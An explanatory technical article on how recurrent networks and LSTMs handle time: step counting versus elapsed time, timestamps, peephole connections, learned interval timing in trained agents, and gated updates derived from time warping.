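# How recurrent neural networks represent time, and why they cannot sense elapsed time between inputs

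## What does a recurrent network know about elapsed time?

A recurrent neural network is a program that processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward from each item to the next. Like every neural network, it does simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts these weights on examples until the outputs are correct. Engineers have used recurrent networks to transcribe speech, recognize handwriting, translate text and predict sensor readings. Another design, the transformer, has since replaced them in most language work, but recurrent networks remain useful when a program has to respond to a stream of data as it arrives.

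Papers on these networks usually number the inputs with a subscript t and call each update a "time step". Despite this vocabulary, the network's memory can register the order of the inputs but not how much time separates them. The memory changes only when an input arrives, and it stays exactly the same between inputs, whether a millisecond or a month passes.

### One update per input

The rule that defines a recurrent network fits on one line:

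hₖ = F(hₖ₋₁, xₖ)

Here xₖ is the k-th input, a list of numbers that might encode a word, a video frame or a thermometer reading. The hidden state hₖ, also a list of numbers, is the network's memory after that input. The function F contains the trained weights and stays the same throughout the sequence. Applying it once is one step. In the simplest version, which the survey *AI Meets Plasticity* (2026) gives in much this form, F multiplies, adds and then squashes the result:

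hₖ = φ(W xₖ + R hₖ₋₁ + b)

W and R are tables of weights, b is a list of constants, and φ is a fixed function such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which keeps every entry of hₖ between −1 and 1. Another function turns hₖ into the output the task requires.

Elman deliberately left a time variable out of this rule. *Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) was a response to networks that took in a whole sequence at once as a long vector, with the first event in the first slot, the second in the second, and so on. Such a network has a fixed maximum sequence length, and a pattern that starts two slots later is a quite different input. Elman instead fed the items in one at a time and copied the hidden values back in as extra input at the next step, so that time would appear only through "the effect it has on processing".

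Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences, because the error signal that adjusts the weights tends to vanish or blow up as the training procedure carries it back through many steps. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, designed the LSTM to get around this. It adds a second vector, the cell cₖ, along with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every step and uses rather like volume controls. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2016), in *LSTM*, set out the form that most people now use. Leaving aside some optional connections from the cell to the gates, one step runs as follows:

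- forget gate: fₖ = σ(W₁xₖ + R₁hₖ₋₁ + b₁)
- input gate: iₖ = σ(W₂xₖ + R₂hₖ₋₁ + b₂)
- output gate: oₖ = σ(W₃xₖ + R₃hₖ₋₁ + b₃)
- candidate content: zₖ = tanh(W₄xₖ + R₄hₖ₋₁ + b₄)
- new cell: cₖ = fₖ ⊙ cₖ₋₁ + iₖ ⊙ zₖ
- new hidden state: hₖ = oₖ ⊙ tanh(cₖ)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The line for the new cell provides the long-term storage by keeping a fraction fₖ of the old content and adding a fraction iₖ of the candidate. The 1997 design had no forget gate; later researchers added one so that the cell's old content could be cleared. Greff and colleagues compared the standard LSTM with eight variants in 5,400 runs on speech, handwriting and music, and found that the forget gate was one of its two most critical components. The LSTM still follows the one-line rule, with c and h together as the state.

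### Fading by the step and fading by the second

Suppose the forget gate sits at a constant value f and no new content enters. After n steps the cell holds fⁿ times what it held at the start. Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, turned this into a forgetting time,

T = −1 / ln f,

after which the content has shrunk to about 37% of its starting value. T is a number of steps. In their models a step is a word, and they fixed T at 3 or 4 words for the units of one layer and at anything from a few words to thousands in the next. Words are a sensible unit for text. Matching the spread of forgetting times to the statistics of English lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, from 61.4 to 59.7 on the Penn Treebank corpus, and nobody's reading speed entered into the calculation.

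A physical quantity that leaks away, such as the charge on a capacitor, follows a different kind of rule:

dh/dt = −h/τ

The left side is the change in h per second, and the equation makes h decay at a rate proportional to its current value. The solution is h(t) = h(0)e^(−t/τ), so h decays even when no input arrives. *Discrete-Event Continuous-Time Recurrent Nets* (Mozer, Kazakov and Lindsey, 2017) defines the time constant τ as the time the state takes to decay to about 37% of its initial level.

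If the gap between inputs, Δt, is constant, a forget gate of f = e^(−Δt/τ) matches the capacitor's decay at every step. Multiplying the time constant in steps, T, by Δt gives the time constant in seconds, τ = T × Δt, but Δt does not appear in the LSTM's equations.

If a recurrent network's memory keeps 99% of its content at each step, its half-life is 69 steps, because 0.99^69 is almost exactly one half. That is 69 seconds if the network receives one input per second, but only 6.9 seconds if it receives ten per second, even though its weights are the same.

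| Inputs per second | Half-life in steps | Half-life in seconds | Fraction kept per step that would give 69 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69 | 690 | 0.904 |
| 1 | 69 | 69 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 69 | 6.9 | 0.9990 |
| 100 | 69 | 0.69 | 0.9999 |

If an hour passes between two inputs, the cell loses only 1% of its content. Over the same hour, the charge on a capacitor with a half-life of 69 seconds would halve about 52 times, leaving too little to measure.

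### Order, step count and physical time

"Time" can mean the order of the inputs, the number of steps between them, or physical time in seconds. These quantities can vary independently, and using one word for all three causes much confusion.

One of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's experiments isolates order. They gave an LSTM sequences of 100 to 110 symbols, almost all of them random filler. Each sequence had an X or a Y at a random position between 10 and 20, and another X or Y at a random position between 50 and 60. At the end, the network had to report which of the four ordered pairs (XX, XY, YX or YY) it had received. Because the positions varied, an exact count of steps did not help. The trained networks misclassified an average of one sequence in 2,560.

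Recurrent networks can also learn to count a few steps, as Elman's letter experiment shows. He put the consonants b, d and g in random order and followed each b with one a, each d with two i's and each g with three u's. After training, the prediction error was low through each run of vowels and jumped when the next consonant was due, so the hidden state must have carried the number of vowels still to come. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber wrote that all networks trained by gradient methods suffer from a "practical inability to precisely count discrete time steps". They wrote that telling 3 steps from 11 was easy, but telling 99 from 100 seemed to need an additional counting mechanism. Later work added connections from the cell to the gates, partly to make precise timing easier to learn.

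Even a perfect count of steps would not determine how many seconds had passed, because the length of a step depends on the data. Greff and colleagues used the same basic design on speech, where a step lasted 10 milliseconds, and on Bach chorales, where a step lasted a quarter note at any tempo. The original LSTM paper claimed memory spans of more than 1,000 steps. A thousand steps would cover ten seconds of that speech or, at sixty beats a minute, nearly seventeen minutes of Bach. Of the three datasets Greff and colleagues used, only the third, handwriting, included elapsed time as an input, measured from the start of the pen stroke.

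For some data, leaving out elapsed time does no harm. Mozer and colleagues distinguish ordinal sequences, such as the words of a text, which have an order but no timing, from event sequences, such as purchases, phone calls and log-ins, in which each item has a time of occurrence and the intervals may matter a great deal. It also matters whether input is clock-driven or event-driven. Clock-driven input arrives at a fixed rate, like the frames of an ordinary video camera, while event-driven input arrives when something happens. In the event-driven vision sensor used in *Phased LSTM* (Neil, Pfeiffer and Liu, 2016), a pixel produces an event only when its local contrast changes by more than a threshold, so a flickering scene produces many events and a still one may produce hardly any.

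### Why the gaps leave no trace

The claim that an ordinary recurrent network cannot sense elapsed time between inputs follows from four premises.

1. The hidden state changes only when F runs, and F runs once per input.
2. F computes the new state from the previous state and the current input, and takes no other argument.
3. The network starts every sequence from the same initial state h₀.
4. Nothing in the inputs varies with the length of the gaps.

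The first two hidden states are h₁ = F(h₀, x₁) and h₂ = F(F(h₀, x₁), x₂), and later states follow the same pattern. After K inputs, the hidden state therefore depends only on those K values and their order. If two histories have the same values in the same order but different time gaps between inputs, the network applies the same function to the same numbers, so the hidden states agree at every step. The outputs agree too, because the network computes them from the hidden state.

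Suppose a network receives a patient's temperature readings of 37.2, 38.1 and 39.0 degrees, without their times. Readings taken an hour apart would show a rapidly rising fever, while readings from three annual check-ups would probably be unrelated. The network produces the same vector in both cases, so no readout of that vector can distinguish them.

Neither more training nor a larger network lets a recurrent network sense elapsed time, because both change F without changing its arguments. Adding random noise to the update does not help either, because the noise has the same distribution after a long gap as after a short one. In *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with RNNs*, DelMastro, Arora and colleagues (2023) had recurrent networks imitate machines whose rules change with time. The machines take time as an explicit input, but the networks update only on the incoming symbol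 and their own past state, so they have to construct any notion of time from those.

A network that should raise an alarm after ten seconds without a signal will never raise it, because F runs only when something calls it, and nothing does during those ten seconds.

The step from the premises to the conclusion is simple enough to trust. People dispute how often the premises hold in real systems, and whether violating them counts as giving the network a sense of time.

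### The fixed-rate defence

In many applications, inputs arrive at a fixed rate, so a network can measure time by counting steps. If inputs arrive every 0.1 seconds, a network that can count fifty steps can time five seconds. Recurrent networks do learn to time intervals under these conditions. Elman's account of his network mentions "some clock which regulates presentation of the input", and Neil and colleagues point out that the usual discrete-time equations implicitly assume a constant sampling rate.

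Lukoševičius and Uselis (2022), in *Task-Synchronized Recurrent Neural Networks*, show where the seconds go. They begin with a continuous-time model, one whose state follows a differential equation and so has a value at every moment. In slightly simplified form it is

dh/dt = (1/c)(−h + φ(W x + R h)),

where c is a time constant. A computer needs a step-by-step version, so they replace the derivative with the change over one gap, (hₖ − hₖ₋₁)/Δt. This conversion, known as discretization, yields

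hₖ = (1 − a)hₖ₋₁ + a φ(W xₖ + R hₖ₋₁), with a = Δt/c.

That is an ordinary recurrent update with a leak. The gap Δt appears only in the constant a, which designers normally treat as another setting to tune because they assume the gap is constant. A network running at a fixed rate therefore has a value of Δt built into it, and the update does not correct that value if the real gap changes.

So the defence holds only as long as something outside the network guarantees the input rate. That guarantee fails whenever a camera or network link drops frames. Lukoševičius and Uselis observe that losing every component of a sample at once amounts to an irregularity in time. If a video stream loses 1% of its frames, a step counter will be 36 seconds behind after an hour. The error persists because later frames contain nothing that would correct the count.

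The computing load on a smartphone can also make its sensors' sampling rates fluctuate, according to *Using Deep Data Augmentation Training to Address Software and Hardware Heterogeneities* (2018), from Nokia Bell Labs. *Smart Devices are Different* (2015) found that systems for recognizing a user's activity from motion sensors often do significantly worse at large scale than in published results, and attributes this partly to differences in hardware and operating systems. Neither finding shows that timing alone is responsible for the worse performance, because sensors in different phones also respond differently to the same motion.

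Lukoševičius and Uselis isolated the effect of uneven gaps more cleanly. They started with recurrent networks that could continue the trajectory of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, when the data points were 0.01 time units apart, then made the spacing increasingly irregular. The ordinary network soon became unstable, while an otherwise identical network whose update used the true gap deteriorated very slowly. This is a harsh test because chaotic systems amplify small errors, and the ordinary network deteriorated less on a second chaotic system.

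When a laptop goes to sleep, a process that reads a sensor every second stops too, and the network receives the first reading after waking as its next input. The Linux Programmer's Manual, in *clock_getres(2)*, documents one system clock that leaves out time spent suspended and another that includes it. In the manual's sample output, the clocks read 14 hours 33 minutes and 20 hours 11 minutes, so the machine had been suspended for more than five and a half hours since it was switched on. A network stepping once per second whenever that machine was awake would have taken about 52,400 steps in 72,700 seconds. If the machine slept in one stretch, the network would have taken only one step across the entire suspension.

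### Ticks, shadows and leaking charge

For event-driven input, the natural fix is to fill the gaps between events with blank inputs. DelMastro and colleagues did something similar in one task, where a "null" symbol leaves the state of the imitated machine unchanged and the machine's rule depends on whether the number of steps since the last real symbol exceeds a threshold. Each null symbol gives the network a step to count. The forgetting time of Mahto and colleagues also depends on blank inputs, since they derived it for an LSTM that keeps receiving zeros after its last real input, and the cell stops fading if the zeros stop.

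Blank inputs work because they turn event-driven input back into clock-driven input. Something outside the network has to issue the ticks at a steady rate, because dropped or delayed ticks spoil the count just as dropped frames do. The ticks also take computation, since one every millisecond through an hour of silence means 3.6 million updates with no event to process. Neil and colleagues make a related complaint that event-based sensors' potential to save power is wasted if the network behind them has to update at a high fixed frequency.

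The argument also fails in a second case, when the inputs contain evidence of elapsed time. A robot that looks into a room before and after a gap may find that the shadows have moved, a candle is shorter, or somebody has moved a cup. The input values then depend on the length of the gap, contrary to the argument's premise, so the network can in principle learn to estimate the interval. How much it can learn about the interval depends on the scene. Shadows indicate the time of day but not how many days have passed, and a moved cup shows only that there was enough time to move it. A windowless storeroom may look the same after a week, in which case the inputs would not reveal how long the gap was.

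A recurrent network can learn how much time typically passes between inputs, but it cannot measure how much time actually passed. Someone who buys a printer and then a refill cartridge has probably let some weeks pass, and a network trained on purchase records could come to associate the cartridge with a gap of that length. It would then produce the same estimate for two customers with identical purchases, even if one of them bought the cartridge the next morning.

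No physical system senses time directly. An hourglass depends on falling sand, a quartz watch on a vibrating crystal and a brain on chemistry, so a recurrent network is not unusual in needing time steps or indirect cues in its input. Its problem is that its state does not change between inputs. A leaking capacitor's charge serves as its memory and keeps draining during a silence. The length of the silence can be calculated from the remaining charge as t = τ ln(h(0)/h(t)), where τ is the time constant, if the starting charge is known and enough is left to measure. Biological neurons also update in continuous time, without waiting for a shared step, as Neil and colleagues note.

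The computer that runs a recurrent network also has many changing processes, including a processor clock that ticks billions of times a second. But engineers build digital memory to hold a stored number unchanged until a program overwrites it, and F does not take the clock's tick count as an argument, so the hidden state does not record how many ticks pass between inputs.

### Timestamps and the outside clock

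One can make the connection by hand, by passing the gap to the network as a number:

hₖ = F(hₖ₋₁, xₖ, Δtₖ)

Mozer and colleagues built a network in which the stored content decays between events by a factor e^(−Δt/τ), where Δt is the measured gap. A half-life of 69 seconds therefore stays at 69 seconds whatever the input rate. How much the measured gaps improve a network's performance is a question for experiments. The network still cannot sense elapsed time directly, because its state is a function of the input values and the reported gaps. Two histories with the same values and the same reported gaps produce the same state, however much the real gaps differ.

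The reported gap between inputs can differ from the real one, and how it differs depends on which clock the programmer picks. Suppose a memory has a half-life of six hours and was formed when the machine in the Linux Programmer's Manual's example started up. About 19% of the memory remains by the clock that excludes time the machine spent suspended, and 10% by the clock that includes it. Nothing inside the network indicates which figure is right. The manual also lists a wall clock, which jumps when an administrator resets it. If someone sets that clock back by an hour between two closely spaced inputs, Δt is negative and the decay factor rises above 1. Unless the programmer has guarded against this, a memory that should have faded grows by about 12%.

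## How do recurrent networks measure an interval when inputs arrive at a fixed rate?

A network that times an interval by counting steps needs a hidden state that keeps changing predictably while nothing of interest arrives, and an output that responds when the state reaches a particular value. Training can produce both, and researchers have found totals that rise and fall, oscillations, and fixed sequences of states inside trained networks.

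### Giving the gates access to the count

An LSTM cell can count by addition. If the forget gate stays at 1 and every step adds 0.02, the cell holds 0.98 after 49 steps and 1.00 after 50. Acting on that count is harder, because the standard gates take the current input and the previous hidden state as arguments, but not the cell itself. The cell's content reaches them only through the hidden state, hₖ = oₖ ⊙ tanh(cₖ), where it is scaled by the output gate oₖ. A network that has to stay silent until the right moment can close its output gate, but then the gates no longer receive the count needed to open it on time.

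With the output gate fully open, the hidden state differs by about 0.0085 between step 49 and step 50. With the gate 1% open, the difference shrinks to 0.000085, which is very little for a gate to act on.

Gers, Schraudolph and Schmidhuber (2002), in *Learning Precise Timing with LSTM Recurrent Networks*, repaired this with "peephole connections", which run from the cell directly to the gates. Each gate gets one extra term, the cell's content multiplied by a learned weight p:

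- forget gate: fₖ = σ(W₁xₖ + R₁hₖ₋₁ + p₁ ⊙ cₖ₋₁ + b₁)
- input gate: iₖ = σ(W₂xₖ + R₂hₖ₋₁ + p₂ ⊙ cₖ₋₁ + b₂)
- output gate: oₖ = σ(W₃xₖ + R₃hₖ₋₁ + p₃ ⊙ cₖ + b₃)

The network updates the cell before it computes the output gate, so the gate uses the new cell content cₖ. Suppose p₃ is 500, b₃ is −495 and the other terms are zero. At step 49 the sum inside σ is −5 and the gate is less than 1% open. At step 50 the sum is +5 and the gate is more than 99% open.

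The main test was to distinguish sequences of spikes 50 steps apart from those with spikes 49 steps apart. An LSTM with peepholes learned to do this without any training examples of shorter, easier intervals. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had expected a distinction about this fine to need an additional counting mechanism. The network of Gers and colleagues also learned to generate steady streams of precisely timed spikes without an external reset signal or the correct previous outputs as a guide. Peepholes make this possible in principle because they give the forget gate access to the count, so the gate can erase it and the count can restart from zero.

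These results are more than twenty years old, and later tests have made peepholes look less necessary. When Greff and colleagues removed them, performance on speech, handwriting and music did not change significantly, although none of those tasks measures how precisely a network can time an interval. *RUDDER* (2018), a paper on learning from delayed rewards, reports earlier experiments in which peepholes helped only with time series, not with language or biological sequences.

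In cybertronai's *timing-counting-spikes*, a small modern reimplementation, the network receives two spikes between 30 and 60 steps apart and has to produce a third after the same interval, on exactly the right step. Over seven training runs with different random starting weights, LSTMs with peepholes succeeded on 88.1% of test sequences and LSTMs without them on 87.3%. The peephole version did better in three runs, the plain version did better in three, and one was a tie. These results show that a plain LSTM can time intervals of this length to the step, but they don't refute the 2002 findings, because the intervals were shorter than many in the original work and the training method was newer. The plain LSTM can do this possibly because it has many cells, so it can leave the output gate of one cell open, count there, and learn an output that ignores that cell until the count is high enough.

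### Counting up and counting back

The reimplementation also shows the internal state of a trained peephole network. In one example, the input spikes come at steps 3 and 59, so the network should respond at step 115. After the second spike, the value of one of the network's eight cells rises steadily while the input is blank and crosses a threshold at step 115.

In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) found a counter in a much larger system. Their agent, a network that chooses actions and learns from rewards, looked at a simulated screen and moved its gaze in small increments. In each trial, it fixated on a cross and a target appeared. A red flash marked the start of an interval and a yellow flash marked its end. The agent then had to wait the same length of time before moving its gaze onto the target. It earned a reward if the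 two intervals matched within a tolerance that tightened as it succeeded. The intervals ranged from 10 to 100 frames in steps of 10, or 167 to 1,667 milliseconds at 60 frames per second.

The LSTM version reached near-perfect accuracy. It also handled intervals it had not been trained on, including some outside the trained range, so it had not simply memorized ten durations.

To see how it did this, Deverett and colleagues reduced the activity of its 128 LSTM cells to the single combination that varied most. That combination rose steadily during the first interval, began to fall at the yellow flash, and reached its initial value when the same amount of time had passed again. Such a mechanism would explain the generalization. If the value rises by a fixed amount per frame for n frames and then falls by the same amount per frame, it returns to its starting point after another n frames, whatever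 n is, so the weights don't have to store any particular duration.

The counter matches the LSTM agent's behaviour well, but the agent may not have relied on it alone. The agent kept its gaze near the cross while measuring the first interval, then moved it steadily towards the target while reproducing the interval. Its gaze position therefore also carried information about how much of the wait had passed.

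### Oscillations

A network that has to act at regular intervals can use a repeating state instead. In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025) trained agents to watch a video one frame at a time and mark every second, third, fourth or fifth frame, with a separate agent for each interval. Each agent gained a point for a correct mark and lost one for a wrong or missing mark. Each had a 256-unit LSTM layer between the part that processed the image and the part that chose the action.

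In the agent trained on four frames, most LSTM units oscillated with a period of four frames (0.25 cycles per step). The dominant pattern across the layer, which accounted for 56% of the variation in activity, had the same period. Units with strong connections to the "mark" action oscillated with larger amplitudes than units with weak connections to either action. In another version of the task, where a red frame signalled when to start, the strong oscillations at about the target frequency appeared only after that frame.

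A network that acts on every fourth frame must contain some activity with a four-frame period, so the oscillations are weaker evidence of a dedicated timing mechanism than they may seem. The intervals are also very short. Marking every fifth frame requires a network to distinguish only five states, while Deverett and colleagues' task involves 100 frames.

A recurrent network can produce both ramps and oscillations because of the arithmetic of its updates. Near a resting state, a simple recurrent network behaves approximately like repeated multiplication by a table of numbers. The table has characteristic patterns of activity, and each step scales a pattern by a factor r and rotates it through an angle θ.

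- If θ is zero, the pattern grows or fades without turning back. For r below 1 it has a forgetting time of −1/ln r steps, just as an LSTM cell does.
- If θ is not zero, the pattern goes round in a cycle of 360/θ steps, with θ in degrees. A four-step cycle needs a rotation of 90 degrees per step.

Jarne, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Parametrized Dynamics*, found both solutions in 100-unit networks trained on the same task. In the simplest task, a network received a positive or negative pulse and had to report its sign after a learned delay, with no cue to signal the end of the delay. Activity ramped or decayed in some networks, while others oscillated and represented elapsed time by the number of cycles completed. Both types performed about equally well. Networks more often oscillated when the task's delay was fixed and ramped when it varied.

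That pattern fits the two agents. Deverett and colleagues varied the interval from trial to trial and found a counter, while Pednekar and colleagues trained each agent on one interval and found oscillations. The agents also differed in their tasks, rewards and training methods, so the comparison is only suggestive. Jarne and colleagues found that oscillations were also more likely when the initial weights formed an orthogonal matrix, a table of weights that rotates or reflects patterns without stretching them.

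A network can also combine these mechanisms. *When and How-Long* (2016) describes a continuous-time network in which oscillating input drives a ramp whose height measures the interval. In most of the networks of Jarne and colleagues, no single unit acts as the clock. They removed units one at a time, and for more than 90% of the units, the removal made the network's output stray further from its target than any well-trained network's output did.

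### Sequences of states

A network can also time an interval by going through the same series of states whenever a certain event occurs, which doesn't require activity that rises steadily or cycles. If the state 40 steps after a flash is always the same and differs from the state at 39 steps, a trained output can respond to it.

Bi and Zhou (2019), in *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models*, studied this in a firing-rate network, which neuroscientists use to imitate the average activity of biological neurons. The task resembled the one for Deverett and colleagues' agent but was harder. Two pulses marked an interval of 400 to 1,400 milliseconds, and a "go" signal followed after an unpredictable delay. The network had to measure the interval, store it during the delay, and reproduce it by acting when the same amount of time had passed after the signal.

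It used a different mechanism for each part.

1. After the first pulse, the state followed almost the same path in every trial until the second pulse arrived. The position on the path at that moment represented the interval.
2. During the delay, the state moved more and more slowly and settled near a line. Its position on the line was proportional to the interval, and nearby states neither merged nor drifted apart.
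3. After the "go" signal, the state followed paths of a similar shape for all intervals but at different speeds. In the part of the activity that showed this most clearly, the speed was inversely proportional to the interval.

In each phase, the units tended to reach peak activity one after another. On average, connections from units that peaked early to those that peaked late were stronger than connections in the opposite direction, which would push activity along the sequence.

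The LSTM agent's counter falls at a fixed speed from a height that depends on the interval, whereas Bi and Zhou's network follows a similar path each time and adjusts its speed. Both methods produce the right wait. The counter can start falling as soon as the second flash arrives, but in a task with a delay of unknown length after the interval, a network must first stop counting and hold the result.

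Bi and Zhou's network was less accurate at the ends of its trained range, where it made short intervals too long and long ones too short, so they analysed only intervals between 600 and 1,200 milliseconds.

Models of this type often begin as differential equations, but Bi and Zhou used a discrete update. It has the same kind of leak as the update of Lukoševičius and Uselis, but with the constant fixed at 1, so each state comes entirely from the recurrent connections and the new input. They set each step to 20 milliseconds, but because the constant is fixed, that figure doesn't affect the update. An interval of 1,200 milliseconds is simply 60 steps, and the same weights and inputs would have produced the same activity if they had described each step as 20 seconds.

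A recurrent network may need little training to produce state sequences. Deverett and colleagues also tested an agent whose LSTM had fixed random weights, so only the layers before and after the LSTM could learn. It learned the task as well as an agent with a trainable LSTM. The study did not establish how this agent kept time. A plausible explanation is that even a random recurrent network passes through different states after a flash, and the trainable layers learned to use them.

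Networks can also encode elapsed time when their task does not require it. Bi and Zhou trained some networks only to remember a location or compare two stimuli across a delay. More of the networks' activity varied with time when the delay was fixed than when it was unpredictable. A network trained at a fixed input rate on regular events may therefore learn to depend on step counts even if nobody intended it to measure time.

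### Keeping time outside the network

Deverett and colleagues also replaced the LSTM with a feedforward network, which has no hidden state and chooses each movement from the current image alone. This agent learned the task, but more slowly and less accurately than the LSTM agent. That it learned at all is surprising, because the screen looks the same throughout the wait, so the network should be unable to distinguish a wait of 10 frames from one of 90.

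The agent measured the interval by moving its gaze. After the red flash, its gaze moved in small steps along a fixed path. At the yellow flash, it switched to a second path, which ended at the target. The longer the first interval, the further the gaze had moved along the first path when the yellow flash came, and the longer it took to reach the target. The image depended on where the agent was looking, so each new frame showed how far its gaze had moved, and this position served as the memory that the network lacked.

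Deverett and colleagues call this "autostigmergy", after stigmergy, biologists' term for coordination through traces in a shared environment. They compare it with an experiment in which rats trained to wait for a particular interval developed a fixed routine of movements that filled the time.

The agent's errors also resembled those of people and monkeys. Its responses varied more at longer intervals, with a spread that grew roughly as the interval to the power 0.7. Independent errors at each step would give a power of 0.5, and a random error in the overall pace would give 1. The agent also tended to overestimate short intervals and underestimate long ones when reproducing them, as Bi and Zhou's network did at the ends of its range.

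This method relies on learning a long chain of movements that brings a reward only at the end. When Deverett and colleagues split each 100-frame stretch of experience into 10-frame pieces for the reinforcement-learning updates, the feedforward agent performed much worse, but the LSTM agent did not.

The agent's gaze moves only when the network issues a movement, once per frame, so tracking an interval by gaze position does not give the agent access to physical time. A sand timer on the screen would, because the sand would fall whether or not the agent received any frames.

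### Blank frames still count

Pednekar and colleagues tested their trained agents on videos that differed from the training video, including a blank one. The oscillations continued, and the agents still made correct marks. They conclude that the agent had internalized its timekeeping and showed "minimal reliance on its environment".

The agent did not need moving objects or changes of scene to keep time, but it still depended on the environment to deliver the frames. With a constant input x, the update becomes hₖ = F(hₖ₋₁, x), which can carry the state through its cycle indefinitely, as long as frames, even blank ones, keep arriving to trigger each step.

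When a video freezes, the player may keep sending copies of the last frame at the normal rate, or it may send nothing until the connection recovers. A person watching would see the same still picture either way. A recurrent agent that marks intervals should keep marking them if the copies keep arriving. If no frames arrive, its state stops changing, so an agent that was one frame away from its next mark when the connection failed is still one frame away when the connection returns.

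### From 60 frames per second to 30

Halving the frame rate affects some timing tasks more than others. The figures below assume an ideal counter, trained at 60 frames per second, that responds to every frame the same way at both rates.

| Task | Frames counted at 60 per second | Result at 60 per second | Frames counted at 30 per second | Result at 30 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a learned interval of 1 second | 60 | 1 second | 60 | 2 seconds |
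| Measure a 1-second interval and reproduce it | 60 up, 60 down | 1 second | 30 up, 30 down | 1 second |
| Decide whether a 1.5-second interval exceeds a learned limit of 1 second | 90 | "longer" | 45 | "shorter" |

A learned one-second interval doubles when the frame rate drops from 60 to 30 frames per second, because the weights encode a count of 60 frames. Likewise, an agent trained to mark every fourth frame would make a mark every 67 milliseconds at 60 frames per second and every 133 milliseconds at 30. The decision in the last row is wrong for the same reason, because the network learned to treat 60 frames as a second and so treats 45 frames as less than a second.

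Deverett and colleagues' LSTM agent should still reproduce intervals correctly in seconds at 30 frames per second, because its counter slows equally while measuring and reproducing the interval, and the two errors cancel. The counter rises half as far in a second, then still takes a second to come down. The agent's timing would be coarser, with one frame every 33 milliseconds instead of every 17. Its shortest training interval, 167 milliseconds, would last only 5 frames, below the range of 10 to 100 on which it trained. Success at this task therefore shows that an agent can match one number of frames to another, but is little evidence that it can measure seconds.

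The cancellation also requires the frame rate to stay the same during the trial. If the rate drops from 60 to 30 frames per second at the yellow flash, a counter that rose for 60 frames still needs 60 frames to fall, which takes 2 seconds instead of 1. If the rate rises from 30 to 60 instead, the network reproduces a 1-second interval as half a second.

A real change of frame rate would disturb the network in other ways. At half the rate, moving objects travel twice as far between frames, and a flash of fixed duration fills half as many frames. In Bi and Zhou's experiments, each pulse lasted 60 milliseconds, or three steps. At half the rate, it would last only one or two steps, and the network never received pulses that short in training.

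## What happens to an LSTM when the pace of its input changes?

Time warping means playing the same signal faster, slower or at a varying pace. Two people who say the same sentence at different speeds produce roughly the same signal, warped in time, and changing a camera's frame rate warps the video that a network receives. An LSTM can learn to handle many such warpings because its gates control how quickly its memory changes. This works only if the time steps are short enough to capture the changes in the signal and the inputs contain some evidence of the pace.

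A warp is an increasing function c. At time t, the network receives x(c(t)), the value of the original signal x at position c(t), instead of x(t). The slope of c is the pace. If a program writes every character of a text four times in a row, the pace is 1/4, because the network advances by one character of the original text every four steps. At a pace of 2, the network receives only every second character.

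### From a plain network to a gated one

Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can Recurrent Neural Networks Warp Time?*, showed that gates emerge from the requirement that a recurrent network be able to handle warped input. They began with the simplest recurrent network:

hₖ = φ(W xₖ + R hₖ₋₁ + b)

Subtracting hₖ₋₁ from both sides leaves the change in the state over one step:

hₖ − hₖ₋₁ = φ(W xₖ + R hₖ₋₁ + b) − hₖ₋₁

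Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation on a computer, multiplies the current rate of change by the length of a step and adds the result to the current value. The line above is therefore an Euler step of length 1 for the equation

dh/dt = φ(W x + R h + b) − h.

Now suppose the signal runs at a constant pace α. To treat it as before, the state has to go through the same values α times as fast, so the whole right side is multiplied by α. An Euler step of length 1 then gives

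hₖ = α φ(W xₖ + R hₖ₋₁ + b) + (1 − α) hₖ₋₁.

This is a leaky network, and its update has the same form as that of Lukoševičius and Uselis. The plain network is the special case α = 1, in which each step overwrites the whole state. Tallec and Ollivier argue that because α is fixed at 1 in a plain network, putting a few blanks between the items of a sequence can make an easy task impossible for it to learn. A leaky network only has to learn a smaller α to handle the blanks.

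If the pace varies, α has to vary too. The network doesn't know the pace in advance, so Tallec and Ollivier replaced α with a trained function of the inputs, gₖ:

hₖ = gₖ φ(W xₖ + R hₖ₋₁ + b) + (1 − gₖ) hₖ₋₁

The pace is always positive because the signal never runs backwards, and the Euler step is accurate only if the pace is not much above 1. The function σ, which LSTMs already use for their gates, has a suitable range of 0 to 1. Each unit can also have its own g, so that different parts of the memory run at different speeds.

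The result closely resembles the LSTM's cell update, cₖ = fₖ ⊙ cₖ₋₁ + iₖ ⊙ zₖ. The input gate i corresponds to g, and the forget gate f corresponds to 1 − g. An LSTM computes the two gates separately, so they need not sum to 1, and it also has an output gate, which has no counterpart in the derivation.

The derivation shows that for any gated network and any reasonable warp, there is another gated network that processes the warped signal the way the first processes the original. Training still has to find that other network. Tallec and Ollivier point out that W, R and b can stay the same, so in principle only the gates have to change. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), a long treatment of neural networks in terms of symmetry, repeats the derivation and warns that a gated network trained on one warp usually can't handle a different one without retraining. It makes an exception for a uniform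 change of pace, where multiplying the gate values by α is enough.

### A gate of g gives a memory of about 1/g steps

If the gate g is constant and no new content arrives, the memory fades as it does under a constant forget gate of 1 − g. The forgetting time is −1/ln(1 − g) steps, which is close to 1/g when g is small, so a gate of 0.01 gives a memory of about 100 steps.

Tallec and Ollivier used this to choose the gates' biases, the constants b₁ and b₂ in the LSTM equations, before training begins. If the other terms in a gate average to zero, the gate's value is usually near σ(b), where b is its bias. For a memory of T steps, the forget gate should start near 1 − 1/T and the input gate near 1/T, which requires a forget bias of ln(T − 1) and an input bias of −ln(T − 1).

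| Forget bias | Forget gate | Memory in steps (1/g) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 8.4 |
| 4.6 | 0.990 | 100 |
| 6.9 | 0.999 | 1,000 |

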